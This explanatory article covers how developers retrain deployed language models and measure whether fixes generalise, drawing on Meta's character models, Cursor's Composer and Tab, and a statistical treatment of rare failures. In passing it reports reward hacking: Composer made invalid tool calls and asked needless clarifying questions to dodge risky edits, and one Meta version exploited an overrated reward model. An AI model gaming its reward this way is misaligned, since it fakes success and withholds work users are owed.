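# Retraining AI models after release to handle cases their training did not anticipate

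## What retraining after release is, and which cases it is meant to cover

Retraining after release is further training of an AI model that people already use. Developers do it because the model keeps encountering cases that its original training data did not cover, such as an everyday question with an odd catch or an event that happened after data collection ended. The developer gathers some of the cases the model handled badly, trains it further on them and releases a new version. The term covers any further training that changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. Changes to the software around the model do not count, though developers often try those first.

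### How a language model is made

Developers train language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, in stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, to predict each next piece of text from what came before. Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, calls the resulting model a massive auto-complete model, and also describes a middle stage in which developers use better and more specialised text.

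A model that has only been pre-trained does little besides continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2026) prompts one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has gone through the later stages, produces Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

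Those later stages are called post-training, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes them. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers written by people or other models. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers to a prompt and each answer gets a score, called the reward signal. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score can come from a test (such as whether code runs), a human judgement, user behaviour such as a thumbs-up, or a second model trained to predict any of these. OpenAI combines several signals, for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how much each one counts shapes how the finished model behaves.

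Supervised fine-tuning works on one piece of text at a time and pushes the model towards a particular answer. Reinforcement learning, as Lambert explains, works on whole answers and also shows the model what to avoid. He warns that the reward is at best a proxy for what the developer wants, so training hard against it can raise the score while the answers get worse.

Rare cases are a problem for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning because each method improves an average over the prompts the developer has. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, supervised fine-tuning raises the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the example answer. Reinforcement learning raises the average of the reward $r(x, y)$ over answers the model produces. A prompt that nobody collected contributes nothing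 to either average, so if retraining improves the answer to it, the improvement is a side effect. The generalisation of a fix is the size of this side effect, or the extent to which training on some failures also corrects failures that were not in the training set.

### Why the weights stay fixed between versions

Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Nothing a user types changes the weights. An assistant that recalls a user's name is reading it from a separate database, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out.

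Part of the reason is that new training tends to overwrite the results of earlier training, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Manipulation is another worry. Transformer notes that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily make a model racist, and even well-meaning users could gradually wear away its original training.

Testing matters at least as much, because a safety test applies only to the weights that were tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on models that keep learning after release, attributes the main burden of an update to testing and approval rather than computing time, since benchmark reports, security reviews, integration tests and outside approvals all refer to one specific set of weights. Customers have a simpler version of the same concern. "If it worked yesterday, it should work today," says Gabe Goodhart, an IBM architect,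 in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*.

New versions can still follow each other quickly. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the software company Cursor ships a retrained version of its coding model as often as every five hours, but tests each one first. Numbered releases were still the norm in November 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Models that rewrite their own weights remain at the research stage. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes one whose best edit raised its score on maths problems by 6.6 percentage points, but the newspaper found no independent replication.

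A fix normally reaches users as part of a new version, which also goes to people who had no complaint about the old one. The new version may work less well for some of them. A case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong is called a regression.

### Three kinds of case that training can miss

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a model's training data and those it receives in use. A study in *Nature Medicine* suggests how much a change of input can matter. Oxford researchers gave several chatbots, including GPT-4o, written scenarios covering ten medical conditions, and the chatbots identified the condition 95 percent of the time. The figure fell below 35 percent when people presented the same medical scenarios in conversation, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. These models are now old and, strictly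 speaking, the study compares testing with use, not training with use.

AI models can fail on a rare variant of a familiar task. In February 2026 a question circulated on social media: "I want to wash my car, the car wash is 50 metres away ..." All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up check of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials. The paper's own tests found the same mistake in questions about filling a tank at a petrol station and replacing a flat tyre at a tyre shop. Six of the seven downloadable models it examined most closely answered only 9 of 108 such prompts correctly. Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus call such inputs outliers.

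The models seem to lack the habit of applying a known fact in an unusual setting, rather than knowledge about cars, and a developer cannot fix that by adding more facts. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) put 1,145 questions with a similar trap to twelve models. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8 percent of cases. When the researchers removed the misleading task and asked about the underlying fact, models that had just failed could often supply it. The researchers selected questions that provoke failures, so the results do not show how often ordinary users run into the problem.

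Retraining can address uses that the developer did not plan for. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, far more than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. The individual messages may be ordinary, but a developer who has not considered a use has probably not decided what a good answer to it looks like. Without that decision, there are no suitable example answers for the model to copy and no reward signal that scores the right thing.

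Retraining is meant to cover changes in the world after a model's training data ends. On 3 January 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) gives September 2024 as the end of that version's training data. More careful use of the older data could not have put the event into the model's weights.

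### Repairs that leave the weights alone

Developers can also fix a released model in quicker ways than retraining, and they often use several at once. One is to return to the previous version, which removes the update's improvements along with its faults and doesn't fix failures that both versions share. This can also take time. When OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, the full return took around 24 hours.

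A developer can release a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions it places ahead of every conversation, within hours. OpenAI made such a change late on the Sunday night before that return began. This method suits faults that the developer can describe in a sentence, and it needs no training data, but the fix may not last. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes a common pattern in which somebody patches the prompt, closes the ticket and eventually sees the same class of mistake again.

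Experiments on the car-wash question partly support that complaint. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested a prompt that makes the model reason in a fixed structure. Used alone, the prompt produced the right answer in all 20 trials, and in all 100 trials of a repeat run. Inside two longer prompts like those used in commercial products, the same text produced the right answer in 0 of 20 trials and 6 of 20 trials. These poor results are the ones that matter to a developer, because a commercial system prompt has to include instructions for many other tasks.

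Researchers also disagree about what a successful prompt achieves. Wu and colleagues found that light prompting closes much of the gap on their trap questions. Li and colleagues paired each trap with a nearly identical question that has no trap in it, and most of the benefit vanished. Only one of the twelve comparisons they had specified in advance showed an improvement. For example, a model that has merely become more cautious will still answer "drive" when a user asks whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card, even though the errand doesn't require a car. Wu and colleagues' benchmark consists of traps, so a prompt that makes a model treat every question as a trap would do well on it. The paired test is therefore the better guide to whether a repair has worked.

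A filter is a separate rule or model that checks the main model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. Developers can deploy a simple rule about as fast as a new prompt, while a trained filter needs its own training examples. Filters suit outputs that nobody should receive. They can't replace a bad answer with a good one, and they would do little to stop the advice to walk to the car wash, because it contains nothing objectionable.

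Routing sends a request to a different model, or to a person, when the usual model is a poor choice for it. Changes to the routing rule take effect immediately. Microsoft sells a model called Decision-1.1 for this purpose. According to *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026), the model attaches a confidence score to each decision so that an application can defer when confidence is low. Routing helps with a rare case only if something marks the case as unusual, and the car-wash question looks ordinary.

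When the world has changed since a model was trained, the obvious repair is to supply the missing information at run time, through web search or a document store. This works as soon as the source is up to date. When the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s researchers put the Maduro question to ChatGPT on 5 January, it used web search and answered correctly. They thought it unlikely that OpenAI had retrained the model in two days, and concluded that ChatGPT had earlier failed in deciding whether to search. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's assistant had handled the question on the first day. Search could therefore supply the answer, but an automated routing step had to trigger it. Perplexity, a search assistant, also failed. A spokesman said its system had flagged *Wired*'s question as likely fraud and used less computing power on it.

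Information supplied in this way is also easy to withdraw. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a developer can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel sets out a more ambitious version of the idea, in which updating the weights from use might be unnecessary if a model could hold six months of on-the-job experience in its prompt. That would supply missing information, but it is less clear that it would help with the car wash, where the models already had the fact they needed.

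The last alternative is to restrict where the system operates. A driverless-car company can keep its cars out of a district or off the road in bad weather, and a software company can limit a model to certain customers. A restriction can take effect at once, and it covers failures nobody has identified, provided they occur only where the system no longer operates. But the excluded uses are lost, and the system is no better when the restriction is lifted. The restriction also does not prevent failures where the system is still allowed to operate. Exame reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have debated keeping some future models inside the laboratories, and that Anthropic said doing so would not eliminate the risks.

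Retraining is usually slower than any of these, and earlier test results may no longer hold afterwards. But it changes the model's own behaviour, and the change could extend beyond the cases in the training set.

### Two questions about every fix

Retraining a model on one failure may not fix similar failures that nobody collected. Suppose a developer retrains a model on the car-wash question until it reliably answers "drive". The correction may apply only to that question. It may also carry over to the petrol station and the tyre shop, in which case it has removed a whole failure type, a group of inputs on which the model fails for the same reason. Or it may go too far, so that the model recommends driving even to buy the gift card. Models already make this kind of error. In the paired test by Li and colleagues, all ten models chose the cautious action when nothing called for it, in 12 to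 39 percent of trials, compared with about 10 percent for human raters.

The number of corrections a developer ships does not show how reliable the model has become. A developer who ships one every month may have fixed most of a limited set of failure types, or there may be so many rare types that each correction hardly changes the unseen failure rate, which is the chance that the next use meets a type of failure nobody has yet observed.

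No single kind of evidence settles both questions. Theoretical models can be used to estimate how much risk remains after a given number of fixes, but only by assuming how common the remaining failures are. Developers' product tests use real traffic, often in an A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old or the new version. These tests report averages, so they can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, removing it completely raises the share of good conversations by a thousandth of a percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from noise. In controlled experiments, researchers can hold some failures back from training and check whether the fix covers them. This tests generalisation most directly, although the researchers still choose what to hold back. Case reports add failures that no tester thought of, but they seldom include the number of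 uses in which nothing went wrong, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

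## How developers retrain live products, and what their own tests show

Developers who retrain a live product work in a loop. They log how people use the model, look for bad answers, select and label examples, train on them, check for regressions and release the new version. Its use then supplies data for the next round. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such loop in unusual detail, covering fifteen successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

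### The loop, step by step

User feedback is easiest to log in a code editor, where a programmer either takes a suggestion or ignores it. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, from the reinforcement learning software project RLinf, describes a plug-in that records an acceptance when the user presses Tab and a rejection when the user makes another edit or lets ten seconds pass. These records can serve directly as the reward signal. Chat logs are harder to interpret, because a user who stops replying may be satisfied or fed up.

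The developer then has to find the failures. Meta pays reviewers to read conversations and always asks them whether the model refused a harmless request and whether it fell back on a stock phrase. These are the failures Meta saw most often, so the search is weighted towards common failures from the start. Developers also use a second language model as a judge, which is cheaper, but somebody still has to tell it what counts as a failure.

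Reviewers can't label millions of conversations, so the developer selects a small part of the log. The reviewers rank two answers to the same prompt or rewrite a bad one. The developer can use rewritten answers directly for supervised fine-tuning. It uses the rankings to train a reward model that predicts which answers reviewers would prefer, then uses that model's scores in reinforcement learning. GitHub uses both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for its Copilot coding assistant, because training on examples alone cannot explicitly teach the model what makes a suggestion bad.

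Finally, the developer runs the new version through a fixed set of tests and compares it with the current one. If it passes, the developer gives it to a random share of users in an A/B test, then releases it to everyone if the results are good.

### The formulas behind the training step

Reviewers supply rankings, while reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. Meta converts one into the other with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Training the reward model means lowering the average of this loss over all ranked pairs:

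$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, including the conversation so far, $y_c$ is the answer the reviewer chose and $y_r$ is the one they rejected. The reward model, with weights $\phi$, gives answer $y$ the score $r_\phi(x, y)$. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that a reviewer would prefer $y_c$. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

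The loss depends only on the difference between scores for the same prompt. Adding 100 to all of them would leave it unchanged, so scores for different prompts aren't comparable. This caused problems when Meta tried to find difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest average scores. Longer conversations scored lower for reasons unrelated to difficulty, and role-play and romantic prompts appeared four times as often as they should have.

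Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights $\theta$ of the main model to raise this quantity:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, $D$ is the set of prompts the developer selected, and $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ is the model's distribution of answers to prompt $x$. The first term is the average score of those answers. The second penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, often the version that training started from. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the new model's own answers, of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two models behave identically,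 and about 2.3 when the new model's answers are typically ten times as probable as under the reference model. $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence.

Meta's reference model is a moving average of the starting model and later checkpoints (saved states of the model during training), so it changes slowly. Meta trains with GRPO, a method that generates several answers to each prompt and favours those that score better than the others. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar penalty in the training of Cursor's coding model. A common way of estimating the penalty becomes very noisy once the model being trained has drifted far from the reference model, so Cursor uses a simpler estimate.

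The penalty offers limited protection against regressions. Like the reward, it is an average over the prompts collected in $D$, so it doesn't measure changes in the answers to other prompts. A strong penalty may still protect those answers indirectly by keeping the weights from changing much.

### How Meta selected its training data

Meta started from Llama 3.1 70B, one of its own general-purpose models. It built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more between August 2024 and March 2025.

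To select prompts, Meta first filtered them for privacy and safety. Another model then converted each remaining prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. Meta grouped the prompts by these embeddings, removed near-duplicates and kept a fixed proportion of the total. It then capped each character's share of the conversations at 3 percent and required at least 10 percent of the samples to be opening exchanges. Meta also monitored language, region, conversation length, difficulty and the user's purpose.

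For supervised fine-tuning, a model generated several answers to each selected prompt and the reward model scored them. Meta kept the best answer as a training example if its score passed a threshold. For reinforcement learning, Meta looked for prompts whose answers scored low or varied widely in score. It came to rely more on the variation, because scores are hard to compare between prompts.

Meta also trained models to predict five user signals: whether the user continued within ten minutes, reacted with a heart, gave a thumbs-up, gave a thumbs-down or wrote feedback. It kept continuation and the thumbs-up, which had performed most consistently and agreed closely with the reward model trained on reviewers' rankings. It used both to rank candidate answers for fine-tuning, and kept them out of reinforcement learning because of several biases:

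- Users often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the signal favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common. The signal therefore rewards flattery, a problem OpenAI also had with thumbs-up data.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions varies between activities, so a signal model can score well by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the answer.
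- The signal models put too much weight on the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

Both signals that Meta kept indicate approval or interest, and neither directly identifies a failure, as a thumbs-down or a written complaint does. With the continuation signal, a failure can even count as a success, because a user who writes back within ten minutes may be correcting a mistake.

### Which steps keep rare inputs and which discard them

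If a log holds a million conversations, ten of them of some rare type, and the developer keeps 1 percent at random, there is a 90 percent chance that none of the ten is kept. Removing near-duplicates improves the odds for unusual inputs, because it shrinks the groups of similar ones. The cap on popular characters gives obscure ones a larger share of the data. Quotas for language or region help minorities only if the developer sets them above those groups' natural share of traffic.

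Near-duplicate removal can also discard a rare case, because embeddings reflect how a text reads. The question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away looks much like any other question about a short trip, so a pruning step could easily treat it as a duplicate of one with the opposite answer.

Later steps work against rare cases more directly. Meta favours prompts with a high quality score, which measures how well the model already understands and responds to them. It drops fine-tuning prompts for which every candidate answer scores below a threshold, although the model may need the most help with these. It also selects prompts whose answers vary widely in score, which finds those the model sometimes gets right but misses those to which it gives the same wrong answer every time. GRPO can't learn much from such prompts anyway, since no answer scores better than the rest.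 The safety filter removes sensitive conversations, so Meta has to cover those with separate safety data. Cursor deliberately favours common cases. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a set of training problems that reflects "the most common use cases", although harder problems get more weight later in training.

Even when a rare prompt makes it into training, the reward model must still score its answers correctly. Nie and colleagues tested each reward model on batches of rankings that reviewers produced after its training data ended. On the 29 December batch, a reward model trained on data up to 18 November 2024 agreed with the reviewers on 61.9 percent of ranked pairs from existing conversations and 54.6 percent of pairs from live chats. Guessing would give 50 percent. After Meta added the December batch to the training data, agreement rose to 74.2 and 66.9 percent, respectively.

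Adding later batches barely changed the results on earlier ones, and Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch contains relatively distinct preferences. Disagreement among reviewers limits how high these figures can go, but doesn't explain why adding the new batch helped so much. What the reward model learned from one period carried over only weakly to the next, even for ordinary traffic, and there is little reason to expect it to do better on rare cases.

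### What Meta's tests found

Meta typically gave the new version to 10 percent of traffic and the current version to another 10 percent, then compared them over a week. It measured engagement breadth, which is how regularly the average user engaged, and engagement depth, which is how much the people who used the characters engaged with them. The table gives the percentage change for each version released after launch, with approximate 95 percent margins of error.

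| Version | Engagement breadth | Engagement depth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38 (±1.3) | +3.5 (±4.4) |
| 9 | +1.73 (±1.0) | +1.4 (±4.5) |
| 10 | +2.09 (±1.2) | +3.8 (±3.5) |
| 11 | +4.47 (±1.0) | +18.2 (±2.5) |
| 12 | +0.05 (±0.4) | −2.9 (±2.7) |
| 13 | +2.12 (±0.6) | +19.4 (±2.3) |
| 14 | +8.8 (±2.4) | +11.2 (±3.9) |
| 15 | +0.41 (±0.5) | +5.0 (±1.0) |

Six of the eight models beat the baseline on breadth and depth, four of them (versions 10, 11, 13 and 14) by more than the margin of error on both measures. Nie and colleagues summarise the results as seven of eight models beating the baseline, which is true of each measure separately, but version 8 fell on breadth and version 12 fell on depth. Retraining doesn't account for all of the gains, because versions 9 and 10 also introduced image generation.

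Version 12 was the clear failure. Reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards answers that the reward model overrated. The reward model preferred version 12 to its predecessor 70.7 percent of the time on prompts from user traffic, but only 43.7 percent of the time on internal traffic. People who received version 12 used it less. Meta cites this as another reason to keep the user signals out of reinforcement learning, and it now treats a preference rate above 65 percent as a warning.

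The 65 percent limit has weak support. Nie and colleagues write that later versions stayed within it, but they report 68.1 percent for version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 also exceeded the limit and did well. Version 12 had a 27-point gap between the two preference rates, while no other version had a gap above 11 points. A single failure can't establish a rule, but the comparison suggests that a second test from a different source is more useful than a limit on the first test's result.

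The share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 percent in version 2 to 5.8 percent in version 8, but most of this fall came before launch, since version 7 had already reached 7.5 percent. The share also rose along the way, from 17.9 percent in version 4 to 22.2 percent in version 5. These figures come from a language model that judged conversations in which staff and experts mildly challenged the characters. On a broader set of conversations, violations fell less, from about 27 to 16 percent over the whole project.

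Meta's work on Hindi offers limited evidence on whether fixing one failure also corrects related ones. Its model often answered Hindi speakers in English. Meta collected failures from live traffic for fine-tuning, and added ranked pairs to correct a reward model that also favoured English. The failure rate on a hard test set fell from 75 to 1.5 percent. Meta separately measured how often each version answered in the right language. Between versions 13 and 14, the rate rose from 62.1 to 83.3 percent for Hindi, from 44.8 to 90.2 percent for Hindi in Roman letters, and from 58.2 to 91.9 percent for Spanish. The Hindi repair may have reduced wrong-language answers more generally, but Meta may also have trained on Spanish examples. Nie and colleagues describe only the Hindi work, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

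### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor completes this cycle much faster, in about five hours. According to Jackson and colleagues, each cycle starts with billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from users' interactions with the current version of Composer, Cursor's coding model. Software converts users' responses into reward signals, and training updates all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new checkpoint for significant regressions, partly on CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.

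The speed keeps the training data close to the behaviour of the model that Cursor is training. This seemed to matter at Meta, where training the same starting model on prompts from the latest version's traffic instead of older prompts led to 10.6 percent higher engagement depth and 1.6 percent higher breadth. Cursor reported an even shorter cycle for Tab, its autocomplete model. It took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the next round of data.

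In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the retrained model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often. Users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 percent. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, and none of these metrics directly measures mistakes. An edit with a hidden bug can remain in the code for a long time, and a faster answer may be no more accurate.

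The choice of measure can change the apparent result. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that heavy emphasis on acceptance rates could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub therefore began to count how many accepted characters users kept. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain reports that a new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Users may well prefer fewer, more accepted suggestions. But a model can also raise its acceptance rate by making no suggestions on difficult code, without learning to handle the rare cases.

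Composer learned a similar avoidance twice during training. It works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so those calls never received a low score, and the model learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as negative examples.

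The other problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and code it never wrote could not lower its score. The proportion of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward function, which had to discourage needless questions without eliminating useful ones.

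Jackson and colleagues argue that live use makes such gaming easier to catch, because real users object when the model doesn't do its job, so each attempt works like a bug report. This is plausible for a habit that affects a large share of sessions, such as the fall in edits. But a trick that appears only in unusual projects would barely change any monitored average, and the few users who met it might not realise it was part of a pattern.

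Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* points out that in a long task, one bad tool call among hundreds has little effect on the overall reward, so training hardly discourages it. Cursor therefore inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model to behave the same way without the hint. This gives an individual mistake its own training signal, provided that a person or program has spotted it.

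### An automated version of the loop

*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Fastino Labs that uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for most of these steps. The system works on small, specialised models. It reads logged answers that a judge has marked right or wrong, groups the failures by probable cause and sets aside those that training can't fix. It then writes new inputs designed to trigger each suspected weakness and runs them on the deployed model. This probing extends the loop slightly beyond the failures users met, although it still starts from them.

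The training data combine corrected failures with "hard negatives", which are similar inputs that need a different answer. In the car-wash example, the errand to buy a gift card would be a hard negative. The data also include a sample of the old training data, which helps preserve what the model already does well. The system retrains from the original base model each time and accepts the new model only if it gets at most two previously correct test cases wrong. It also repeats this check on the preceding round's test set.

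In its clearest success, Pioneer Agent repaired a model that sorts customer requests into 30 categories. The model had missorted 453 of 2,999 requests, or 15.1 percent. Most of the errors came from pairs of easily confused requests, such as a request to translate something and a request to change the language setting. After training on 1,254 examples, the new model sorted 450 of those 453 requests correctly. The run took an hour and cost an estimated $3.48.

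Atreja and colleagues summarise this as a rise from 84.9 to 99.3 percent, but the first figure covers all 2,999 requests, while the second covers only the 453 that failed. Those failures also supplied the corrections in the training data, so the second figure shows that the model learned the cases it was taught, but is little evidence of how it handles new requests. The regression check was also small, with one new error among 198 previously correct requests. That result is compatible with anything from almost none to about 70 new errors among all 2,546 previously correct requests.

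When the system added 17 examples aimed at two of the three remaining failures, about four other cases began to fail, and the score on the failure set dropped from 99.3 to 98.5 percent. The system then went back to the earlier model.

Atreja and colleagues also compared Pioneer Agent with a simpler method that trains on every logged example, including wrong and misleading ones. They built artificial logs for seven tasks and increased the share of harmful examples from 15 to 40 percent. On trivia questions, the simple method fell less than one point, from 34.0 to 33.1 percent, while Pioneer Agent's best model reached 76.1 percent. The claim that naive retraining degrades performance by up to 43 points comes from this gap between the two methods. The simple method lost more on a set of maths problems, falling from 71.6 to 64.7 percent.

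The comparison also favours Pioneer Agent because it could reject a bad update, while the simple method had to release every update. In a more controlled test on maths problems, where every method received correct labels, Pioneer Agent scored 72.2 percent, against 71.2 percent for a model trained only on clean data. It did slightly worse than that model on the noisy questions. With 572 test questions, a one-point difference could easily be chance. The results support filtering out bad examples before retraining, but they don't show that adding elaborate repair data helps much more than filtering alone.

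### What an A/B test can miss

Companies reported all of these figures about their own products. Outsiders can't rerun Meta's tests on its users or check Cursor's results without the underlying data. Even an honest, well-run A/B test measures averages, and a worked example gives an idea of how much those averages can hide.

Suppose users meet a certain kind of input once in 100,000 uses, or ten times in a million. If the old version fails on 10 percent of these inputs and the updated version fails on all of them, the expected number of failures per million uses rises from one to ten. The update has made the model completely unreliable on this kind of input, while adding nine failures per million uses across the whole product.

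If users are satisfied with 80 percent of answers and each additional failure makes one satisfied user dissatisfied, average satisfaction falls by 0.0009 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, a developer would need about 31 billion uses in each arm of the test. The smallest margin of error in Meta's results, about 0.4 percent, is hundreds of times larger than the effect. If the same update also slightly improved one answer in every thousand, the test would show an improvement, and the product would in fact be better on average.

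An A/B test can still detect widespread damage. If an update worsened a thousand such failure types at once, it would add 9,000 failures per million uses, and a test with about 31,000 uses in each arm would probably show the increase. But the test measures the net effect, so improvements to common requests could hide even this much damage.

Counting the specific failure solves the problem with much less traffic. With a million uses in each arm, a developer who could recognise this failure type would expect to see one failure from the old version and ten from the new. Chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided against the new version only about six times in a thousand. Before release, Cursor similarly tests for particular habits, such as editing code when the user has only asked a question. Such tests work because they ignore the rest of the traffic, but the developer must know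 which failure to look for.

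## Theory: how many rare failures remain after each round of fixes

The unseen failure rate after a round of fixes depends on how many failure types there are and how common each one is.

Suppose that failure type $i$ comes up with probability $p_i$ each time somebody uses the model. A single use misses it with probability $1-p_i$, so $n$ independent uses all miss it with probability $(1-p_i)^n$. If the developer then fixes every type that appeared, type $i$ survives only if all $n$ uses missed it. On average it adds $p_i(1-p_i)^n$ to the remaining failure rate, and the sum over all types is the unseen failure rate:

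$$U(n) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n \approx \sum_i p_i e^{-np_i}$$

The approximation holds when every $p_i$ is small. Common types add little to the sum because the developer has almost certainly seen and fixed them. An extremely rare type will probably survive, but it hardly ever causes trouble. A type contributes most if it occurs about once in $n$ uses, and after a million uses such a type adds less than 4 in 10 million. The sum can therefore be large only if there are thousands of rare types.

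### Two systems with the same failure rate

Two systems can both fail once in 1,000 uses but differ in how many types of failure they have. A concentrated system might have 100 types, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, while a scattered system might have a million types, each with a probability of 1 in a billion. Over a million uses, each developer can expect to log about 1,000 failures, so an average score would not distinguish the two systems.

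In the concentrated system, each type turns up about ten times. The chance of missing a given type is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.000045, so after about 100 fixes the developer can expect about one failure in every 22 million uses.

In the scattered system, each type of failure has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning up. The developer sees about 1,000 of the million types, nearly all of them once, and fixes all the ones it sees. That is ten times as many repairs as in the concentrated system, but each repair removes a type that occurs about once in a billion uses, so the overall failure rate falls only from 1 in 1,000 to 0.999 in 1,000. Halving the rate would take about 693 million uses, and matching the concentrated system's rate would take 10 billion.

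A real product probably has both common and rare failures. If each kind accounted for half of the failure rate, the first million uses would cut the rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,000, but the next million would cut it by only 0.1 percent.

### When one fix covers many failures

The calculations so far assume that each fix corrects only the type that prompted it. Suppose instead that the million types in the scattered system fall into families of $g$ types, and that fixing one type corrects its whole family. If each type has probability $p$, a use hits a given family with probability $gp$, and the failure rate remaining after $n$ uses is $0.001 \times e^{-ngp}$.

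| Types corrected by one fix | Number of families | Failure rate after a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 9.99 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 9.9 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9.0 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.7 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4.5 in 100 million |

A fix that covers 100 types hardly helps here. The exponent $ngp$ is the number of times a typical family appears in the log, and the failure rate stays high until that number passes one, then drops very quickly. Making each fix ten times broader has the same effect as collecting ten times as many uses.

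A repair that corrects only the car-wash question belongs in the top row, while one that corrects every errand that needs the car belongs in a lower row. Developers need experiments to find out which row applies, because the formula doesn't determine it.

### Estimating the remainder from the failure log

The developer doesn't know the probabilities $p_i$, but can estimate the unseen failure rate without them. The method goes back to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). Their estimate is the number of types seen exactly once, $M_1$, divided by the number of uses:

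$$\hat{U} = \frac{M_1}{n}$$

We can see why this works by picking one of the $n$ logged uses at random and pretending it hasn't happened yet. It would bring a new failure type only if its type appears nowhere else in the log, and the chance of picking such a use is $M_1/n$. The developer has already fixed the types seen once, but their number indicates how many other types could easily have appeared in the log but didn't.

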